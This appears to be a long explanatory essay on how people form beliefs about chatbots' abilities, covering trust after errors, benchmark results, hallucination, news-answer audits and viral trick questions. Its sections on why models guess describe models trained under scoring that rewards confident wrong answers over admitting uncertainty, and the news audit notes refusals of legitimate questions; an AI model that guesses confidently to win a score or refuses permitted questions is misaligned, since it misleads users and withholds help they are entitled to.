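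People also tend to assume that an AI that is good at one task will be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with the same simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with its accuracy fixed for each task. For every ten points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next.

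Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to judge an AI afresh on each task. That seems too strict. A system that corrects grammar well probably comes from a competent developer, so some optimism about its travel advice is reasonable. A carry-over of three or four points in ten might even be about right for some pairs of tasks, but users have no easy way to know which.

People generalise from an AI's answer to other questions that seem related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, covering subjects such as law, literature and logical reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change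 their estimate at all, so the researchers used a small language model to find pairs that would change it. They collected 18,972 examples in total. People don't usually generalise from one easy question to every hard one, and the changes in their estimates were regular enough for software to predict.

How people generalise from a model's answers matters because it determines what they ask the model to do. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)), summed over all questions *x*. Here *t* is 1 if model *f* answers the question correctly and 0 if not, and *h* is that question's share of all the questions the user asks. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance, but in real use *h* depends on what the user believes the model can do. A better model can therefore give worse results if users ask it more of the questions it gets wrong.

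In their example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn earlier and find easier. The user sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic and asks it nothing else, so every answer is right. The user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do all mathematics. If the user then asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can and more.

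How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer gains the user one unit and a wrong one loses *c* units, the model is worth using only when the user's confidence is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and 90% when it loses nine times as much. Vafa and colleagues found that larger models matched users' expectations better when mistakes did little harm and people could use a model widely. Larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse when mistakes were serious and people used a model only where they felt nearly certain, because short interactions had made people overconfident about them. These comparisons come from a statistical model of how people generalise, not from observing users choose their own questions, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

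### How much one error costs

The perfect automation schema, the view that a machine is either flawless or useless, predates chatbots. Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, connect it with a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people had human or automated help with a visual detection task. By their account, people at first rely on a machine too much because they assume it is perfect, then rely on it too little after its first errors disprove that assumption. Both tendencies are weaker when the helper is human.

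Research on simpler software uses two other terms for parts of the same pattern. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises algorithm aversion as people abandoning an algorithm after seeing even minor mistakes, and punishing it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Algorithm appreciation means favouring an algorithm over human judgement. The same person can show both, preferring the algorithm until it errs and avoiding it afterwards. Reliance also varied with whether the task seemed objective or subjective, whether people could override the result, and whether the researchers had described the algorithm as a novice or an expert. Much of this work used tools that gave a single recommendation, for example on whether a product was defective, and Anthis and colleagues doubt how far it applies to systems that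 generate text or images.

Maehigashi and colleagues had participants solve sums or judge the emotions in photographs of faces, each with a partner introduced as an AI, a human or a social robot. The partner got 12 problems right, then 12 wrong, then 12 right. People trusted the AI more than the human before the sums began, and on both tasks during the first run of correct answers. The first drop in trust after errors also differed between the AI and the human. The paper is unclear about which drop was larger, but its conclusion that humanlike features might curb both excessive trust and excessive distrust suggests that trust in the AI fell further.

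*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) also reports a harsh response to a first error. Participants rated an AI that had to spot people for a driverless train. Any miss lowered its rating by about 30 points, even when the person was barely visible. The rating fell by about another 12 points when the missed person was easy for a human to see. Participants therefore judged the AI partly by what humans find difficult, but most of the penalty was for making any mistake at all. Because these mistakes could kill someone, the results may reveal little about how people judge a chatbot that suggests restaurants.

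Anthis and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether errors on easy tasks hurt people's opinion of an AI more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the use of the tool on further tasks, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them $0.50. The study software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Participants therefore did best by bidding what they thought using the tool was worth, since a lower bid could only make them miss a good deal.

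More failures lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a gap that could well be chance (*p* = 0.161). The researchers had expected easy failures to hurt more, as earlier experiments on predictive models had found.

The bids also varied surprisingly little with the tool's record. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid $0.50 times the chance of success, so the three average bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The participants had watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, so the record fell by 40 points from the best group to the worst while the implied expectation fell by only 12. Some of the caution in the higher bids probably came from participants' doubts about their ability to write the instructions for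 the new diagrams, and some people dislike gambling. Still, participants who had just seen the tool fail half the time bid an average of 21 cents to use it, so they did not generally think that a machine that makes errors is useless.

Every participant in the experiment saw at least one failure, so the results can't show whether the first error does more damage than later ones, which is the boldest prediction of the perfect automation schema. The results also don't rule out a small effect of easy failures. On a questionnaire, easy failures reduced how useful people expected AI to be significantly more than hard failures did. A follow-up analysis also suggested that easy failures may have had more effect on the bids of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI.

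These results can be consistent with those of Dreyfuss and Raux. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with a strange pattern of errors if the pattern is clear to them. Their participants saw ten attempts, arranged by difficulty, followed by a summary of the failures. Someone who has seen only a single screenshot has to guess the pattern, and will probably assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI. If so, this projection should be strongest in people who know AI mainly from a few striking examples, and the follow-up analysis gives some tentative support for this.

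Biswas and colleagues also found slow learning, with no collapse of trust. Their benchmark treats a person's starting belief as an imagined record of past answers. For example, 70% confidence might count as ten answers, seven right and three wrong. One new error would make that seven right out of eleven, or 64%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would leave them at 67%.

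People sometimes don't hold an error against the AI. In the study by Seymour and colleagues, people frequently blamed themselves for wording a request badly when Copilot failed to find what they wanted. They had picked up tricks for writing requests from friends, social media and trial and error, and there was always another trick they might have tried. People who explain a bad answer this way try to improve their technique and go on believing that the AI would have known the answer if asked properly. Someone who believes AI is hopeless could likewise put a good answer down to luck and keep that belief.

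For chatbots, the evidence supports only a weak version of the perfect automation schema. Its claim that people expect perfection fits poorly with polls in which hardly anyone trusts AI's information almost all of the time. People penalise errors, sometimes heavily, but in the experiments with repeated feedback they kept using or paying for a tool that often failed.

### Whether descriptions of AI change what people believe

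Most people have heard companies, journalists and films describe AI many times before they use it. Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" worry that this wording makes readers overestimate what AI can do. Experiments so far give only limited support to this concern.

Chen and colleagues showed people either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools, and one presented them as companions. In the first study, 470 people then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings, averaging 2.76 against 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for both emotional capacities and capacities like reasoning, but almost nobody thought language models get tired, whichever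 video they had seen. A second study nine months later found the same effect.

On another seven-point question, people who had seen the tool video trusted the models' outputs more (4.77) than people who had seen the companion video (4.31), so a more humanlike picture did not bring more trust. This may be because people expect a tool to work, while a companion can have moods and opinions.

The videos had even less effect on behaviour. When the 604 people in the second study answered factual questions with Theta's help, all four groups agreed with it between 74% and 77% of the time. Only its self-contradictory responses were an exception, as people who had watched the machine video agreed with those 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the whole sample. Knowing how a model produces text may have made them read more critically, but the effect was modest, and Theta contradicted itself far more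 often than a real chatbot would.

Wording alone seems to affect people's views of AI less than a whole video does. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited published articles on language models and recommendation systems into two versions, one with humanlike language and one without. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The topics included who is to blame for AI's harms, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will match doctors and teachers. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on every outcome except one,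 for which it was inconclusive.

To check that reading could change people's views at all, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of their 815 participants articles about the dangers of AI. These readers then had a markedly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, though the second change is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. None of the questions asked whether chatbots give correct answers or are easy to trick. The study is therefore good evidence that humanlike wording has little immediate effect on people's views of AI's place in society, but weaker evidence about the beliefs that AI is easily fooled or all-knowing. Years of such wording might also have effects that a single sitting does not.

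Describing the particular AI that people are about to use may affect their judgment more than describing AI in general. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, the researcher Pataranutaporn describes an experiment in which people received a short statement about a chatbot's inner motives before talking to it. Those who came to think it had caring motives tended to rate it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model, perhaps because a fluent chatbot gives people more to interpret in line with their expectations.

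Dreyfuss and Raux warn that presenting an AI as humanlike can also backfire on companies. The more an AI seems like a person, the more readily people judge it by what humans find difficult, and the more a strange answer will put them off. A company that gives its chatbot a name and a warm manner may attract new users, then lose some of them when the chatbot first makes a mistake that no human would make.

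Using an AI can partly undo the effect of how it was described. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, people who had seen the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 out of 7 if they had not yet worked with Theta and at 5.41 if they had. Ratings showed a similar drop among people who had seen the tool video. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, so the drop may be due more to poor answers than to familiarity. But ratings of the five cognitive capacities measured in both studies had also fallen, from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, even though the models had improved over those nine months.

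## What current systems know and where their knowledge ends

Current models can answer questions that most specialists can't. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Researchers released it in January 2025 because the best models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Each question has one checkable answer that a quick web search won't find. The best score at the start of 2026 was 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of results from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. In September, the best score on the text-only questions was 61.4%.

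Models do even better on some advanced mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. But mathematics is a favourable case, because the answer follows from the question and a model can work towards it step by step. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday or the new price of a visa by reasoning alone.

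Some of the rise in exam scores may come from preparation for the exam. According to the University of Sydney article, developers tune their models to do well on leaderboards. Scale Labs, part of the company that helped create Humanity's Last Exam, keeps some questions private to check for this. It also cautions that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with fixed answers, but not an ability to do independent research.

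Even at face value, these scores fall well short of omniscience. A model that gets 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam probably beats any single person, since nobody is an expert in every subject on it. But the model still misses almost half the questions, even though someone already knows the answer to each one.

### What a model's training leaves out

The most obvious gap is events after the training cutoff. If Vietnam changes its visa rules in June, a model with an April cutoff has only the old rules in its weights. A traveller who asks about them may well get the old rules in the present tense, as they appeared in the training text, and won't be able to tell from the wording that they are out of date.

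Facts that rarely appear in text are a much larger gap in models' knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

The researchers estimate how common such errors should be with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary (invented figures). Turing's method uses that 20% to estimate the chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone who isn't in the text. The model has no information about such people, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. After pretraining alone, it should therefore get at least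 about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in its training text was correct. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text names each one many times.

This estimate builds on a more general result about the difference between recognising a true statement and producing one. The journal Nature published the revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It imagines a list made up half of valid statements from the training text and half of random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed level. If it sorts a share *e* of the list wrongly, the share of errors in the text it generates is at least

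2*e* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and *δ* measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For one person's birthday there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. If *δ* is close to zero, a model that sorts 10% of the list wrongly will produce errors at least 19% of the time, so a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones can't reliably write true ones.

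Rarity doesn't explain every false answer. Books and articles get mentioned on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's references, yet models have often invented publications, including court cases that lawyers then cited. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also sometimes reproduce common human misconceptions, so an incorrect answer need not be a random guess.

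Other facts never reach the training text. Nobody may have written down what a grandmother earned in her first job, and the only record of a company's pay negotiations may be in a private file. Some answers also exist that nobody can feasibly work out, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message without the key.

Nobody can look up the future, but a chatbot can make useful forecasts. The best test of these forecasts is calibration, meaning how closely, over many predictions, the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A chatbot that names the winner of next year's election as flatly as it names the capital of France has given no probability to check.

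### What web search repairs

Web search can fill the first two gaps, because a visa rule from June and an obscure person's birthday may both be on a web page. It can't find a fact that nobody recorded, and it can only find other people's forecasts of the future.

Web search helps only if the chatbot uses it. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none of them searched the web. They gave three different titles, all wrong, and none gave the right year. Dissertations are public, so a search would probably have found the answer.

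A model also needs some knowledge to search well. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of abbreviations, which a model has to understand before it can look for the right thing. If a nurse asks about "MS", the useful pages might be about multiple sclerosis, morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. The paper adds that a model with a poor sense of what it knows may search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it does.

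When a model searches the web, its answer depends partly on the pages it finds. A page may be out of date, or someone may have planted it to mislead. The model can also misreport a correct page, for example by giving the fee for a three-month visa as the fee for a one-month visa.

### Why models guess instead of saying they don't know

A gap in a model's knowledge does little harm if the model says that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or search tools, because some real questions have no available answer. It adds that hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can decline to answer.

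Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% confident scores 0.3 points on average if it answers and none if it declines, so guessing always gives a higher expected score, however low the confidence. Developers then use these scores to choose between training data, methods and finished models, which favours models that guess. Of ten widely used tests the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and Humanity's Last Exam was among the nine that gave none.

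Ranking models by accuracy alone can put the worse model on top. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini would have ranked above it because its accuracy was slightly higher.

Scoring can reward a confident tone as well as guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models learn to appear confident and fluent because those qualities correlate with reward during training. That would fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making it more likely to be right.

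Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with confidence *p* can then expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* reduces this to *p* − *t*, so answering pays only if the model's confidence is above the threshold.

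With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) If a model's confidence is 0.3, the expected score for answering is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it should answer "I don't know", which scores zero. With a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, and the same model should guess. Vafa and colleagues' rule for when a user should rely on a model has the same form. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user should be at least 75% confident that the model is right before relying on it.

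Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix for hallucinations on SimpleQA, using four leading models from late 2025, to see whether ordinary scoring discourages it. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right and wrong. The percentages for wrong answers are calculated from the scores in the paper.

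| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. It also improved every score when there was no penalty and the models had to guess.

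Without the check, telling the models the penalty did not make them cautious enough. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The experiment shows that common scoring rules reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in actual products those rules caused. Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI, and a company that builds models can choose to accept slightly lower accuracy on a leaderboard in return for fewer false answers. Real users also rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so a model would have to infer that an error about a drug dose matters more than one about the meaning of an acronym.

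### How often models guess wrongly in 2026

AA-Omniscience, the test that Jackson and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences, meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no web access, and the instructions say that declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer.

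The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread because it excludes the questions that the model got fully right. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of remaining questions, including those the model declined. In November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

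Scores have risen quickly since then. The table combines Jackson and colleagues' results with two later editions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, from April and September, and with the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39% (GPT-5 and Grok 4) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| April 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
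| September 2026 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Version 1.1, released October 2026 | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

In each row, the most accurate model isn't the one with the best net score. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore around two-thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon's was only 11%, which, with its net score of 54, implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. A user would get more right answers from Claude Fable 5.1, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

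A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge. On the older questions, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question. Gemini 4 Argon's 4%, the lowest rate on version 1.1, is more impressive because Argon is one of Google's leading models. But without its accuracy, we can't tell how many answers Argon withheld to avoid mistakes.

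These rates would greatly overstate the errors in everyday use, since few people ask a chatbot about subjects like coal coke. The test also barely measures knowledge of recent events, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information that first became available in 2025. Software wrote the questions from authoritative sources and another model graded the answers, so some of the grades are probably wrong.

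Memorisation seems to explain little of the results. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on published questions and on questions it had kept private differed by only 0.2 points on average. If models had memorised the published answers, they should have done much better on the published questions.

### News answers and what people learn from them

Tests of short answers don't cover most of the errors that can occur in longer ones. A chatbot may get a date right and still attribute a quotation to the wrong person or present a columnist's opinion as a newspaper's reporting.

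In an audit coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers misrepresented the news.

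Probably fewer than 45% of the answers contained a false fact. A guide to errors that the EBU and BBC released with the audit also includes invented links, incorrect attribution, refusals to answer legitimate questions and an overconfident tone. A reader could learn the right election result from an answer with a broken link. The broadcasters also have a stake in the findings, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Still, journalists are well placed to notice when an answer distorts a story. Wrong attribution also matters in news, because readers use the source to decide what to believe.

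All four products have changed since 2025, so the figure may no longer hold. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster DW, reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

An experiment with British adults gives a more favourable picture because it measured what they believed after using a chatbot. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had recently asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues.

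The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then ran a trial with 1,147 people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

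Research increased people's belief in the true statements and reduced their belief in the false ones, and the effect was almost the same with chatbots as with search. The estimated effect of research was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the estimated difference between the two tools was 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. In a second trial, instructing GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed made no measurable difference.

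The result is a little less firm than "equally effective" suggests. The researchers decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but the plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so either tool could still have a modest advantage. The trial also used models from 2024, compared them with traditional web search, and covered one country and four topics.

The trial and the broadcasters' audit can both be right. People had been writing about the trial's four topics for years, and a model's training helps most with such topics. News is often only hours old, so an assistant has to find the right pages and report them faithfully. People who use a search engine also encounter errors and misleading headlines, and they misread pages, so a chatbot can make many mistakes and still leave its users about as well informed as a search engine would.

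### What a chatbot can know about its user

Besides what the product's memory supplies, a chatbot has whatever the user types, pastes or uploads, and people easily share more than they meant to. Someone who uploads a payslip to ask about one deduction also reveals their employer's name, their salary and perhaps their home address, and the model can use all of it in later replies.

A model can also infer things that the user never stated. If someone writes, "My son starts Year 7 in September, so we can only fly at half-term," the school year suggests England or Wales and a child of about eleven, and the plan to fly suggests some spare income. When the chatbot mentions British school holidays without being asked, it can seem to have looked the family up. Similarly, a shop sign or the colour of a tram in a street photograph may reveal the city.

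Such an inference is only probable, because a family in Dubai whose son goes to a British school could have written the same sentence. If the product saves a wrong guess as a note, the guess may reappear in later conversations, where the user can no longer see what prompted it.

Some people look themselves up in a chatbot. As with Kalai's birthday, if a person's name appears on only one or two web pages, a model that doesn't search the web may invent details such as a career or a home town. If one of these details happens to be right, the person might reasonably suspect that the company keeps a file on them.

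Asking a chatbot "What do you know about me?" is a poor way to find out. The model generates the reply like any other, so it can leave out a saved note or add a guess. If the product lets users open their saved notes, reading them is a better way to check what was saved, although the notes won't show what the model could infer from the next message.

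## Trick questions that people find easy

A chatbot can also get a question wrong when it has all the information it needs, because the wording suggests a wrong answer. People find many of these questions easy, so screenshots of the failures are popular.

### Counting letters

The best-known trick question for chatbots asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but leading chatbots used to answer two. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that this happens because models read tokens, which are numbered chunks of text, rather than letters. If the software splits the word into "straw" and "berry", for example, neither token's number shows how many r's the chunk contains. The model has to learn spelling from training text that spells words out. A person who had only ever heard English spoken would have similar trouble.

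A model can get around this by writing the word with hyphens between the letters, which usually makes each letter a separate token, and then counting the letters. Reasoning models can do this before the visible reply.

By November 2025, the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). The paper presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on this exact question. Slight variations still caused errors. Gemini miscounted when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failed on other examples. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors were.

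The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" went viral because anyone could try it. Developers then trained their models on it, and the models stopped getting it wrong. The old screenshots are still online, often without a date or the name of the model. People who laughed at one have little reason to try the question again, so they can easily go on believing that chatbots can't count the r's, though it is unclear how many do.

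### Riddles with one detail changed

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model trained on many copies of the original riddle may still answer that the horse is called Friday.

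In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 pairs like this and asked nine leading models every question ten times. They also gave 100 adults six questions each.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People, average correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The real riddles fooled people about as often as the altered ones fooled the models. People tended to take trick questions literally, while 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

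Memorisation explains much of this. When the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it, the models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, but the less likely to solve the altered version.

The models had little chance to notice the change, because they answered without extended reasoning and gave only a one-sentence explanation. "How is this possible?" also implies that something needs explaining, and a person might look for a trick after reading it too. But most people got the altered riddles right, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 91% of all the questions correctly, counting both real and altered ones. All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop was the smallest.

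Pictures can produce the same reversal. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal to people. Fascendini and colleagues describe earlier work in which the psychologist Ullman showed models similar pictures with lines that really did differ in length, and the models reported an illusion.

### Arithmetic with an irrelevant sentence

Adding an irrelevant detail to a school arithmetic problem makes it harder for a model. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which Shi and colleagues often confused models by adding plausible but irrelevant sentences to such problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues made the weakness famous in 2024 with *GSM-Symbolic*. In their best-known example, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

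Models probably use numbers that a solution doesn't need because school problems rarely contain any. A model trained on thousands of these problems learns to use every number, as many schoolchildren do.

The 2025 paper *CatAttack* describes an automated search for sentences that could be added after any mathematics problem to make a wrong answer more likely. One was a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The search selected these irrelevant sentences because they worked, so they don't show that every irrelevant remark confuses a model.

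Later tests found the same problem. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on school problems in Bangla fell by about 20% after the addition of two irrelevant details, each containing a number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of the number from the effect of the words around it. Clauses that suggest a use for the number, such as "five of the kiwis were small," lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, judging by the ratios in the paper. Clauses with the same number in a neutral setting, such as "the orchard is on Route 5," lowered it by five to seven points (both examples are invented). Neutral clauses without a number made no measurable difference.

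### The car-wash question

In February 2026 another question went viral. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a post of 15 February in which four chatbots all recommended walking. The question is slightly older, since Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi* reproduces a post of 13 February whose writer had already seen the idea elsewhere.

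Within days, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, and reported the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Only 11 gave the right answer, "drive", on the first try. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, 5 models were right every time and 33 were never right. GPT-5, which had passed the first test, was right seven times out of ten, so a screenshot of a single answer could have shown it getting the question right or wrong.

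On a polling platform, 10,000 people also answered the same question by choosing between two buttons, with no further context, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models did better. Some people probably answered hastily, but the result undermines the claim that every human gets it right at once.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly seven models with downloadable weights favoured "walk" over "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model had fully accounted for the need to bring the car, distance would not have affected its car-wash answer. Instead, the preference for walking weakened with distance in almost the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by roughly the same amount at every distance.

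For example, suppose a distance of 50 metres adds 6 points in favour of walking and the need for the car subtracts 4 (invented figures). The model wrongly recommends walking, by 2 points. At one kilometre, the distance might add only 3 points, so after the same 4-point deduction the model recommends driving. In the experiment, six of the seven models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

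The question kept spreading. In March, Naaz's *Claude beats ChatGPT, Gemini with logical solution to real-life problem* described a video with over two million views in which Claude answered correctly and the other two chatbots recommended walking. One commenter guessed that these "must be" old versions. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes AI sceptics who took the failures as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

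By May, the answer depended heavily on a product's settings. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks ran 51 new tests through ordinary chat windows and counted 21 failures. With extended reasoning off, four GPT models gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With extended reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. In April, DeepSeek R1 had reached the right answer in its written reasoning, but then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". It passed after an update, although nobody outside the company can tell whether DeepSeek had trained it on the question. Mistral's newer model did worse than the one it replaced. Most of these results come from single attempts, so small differences between models mean little.

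### What a right answer proves

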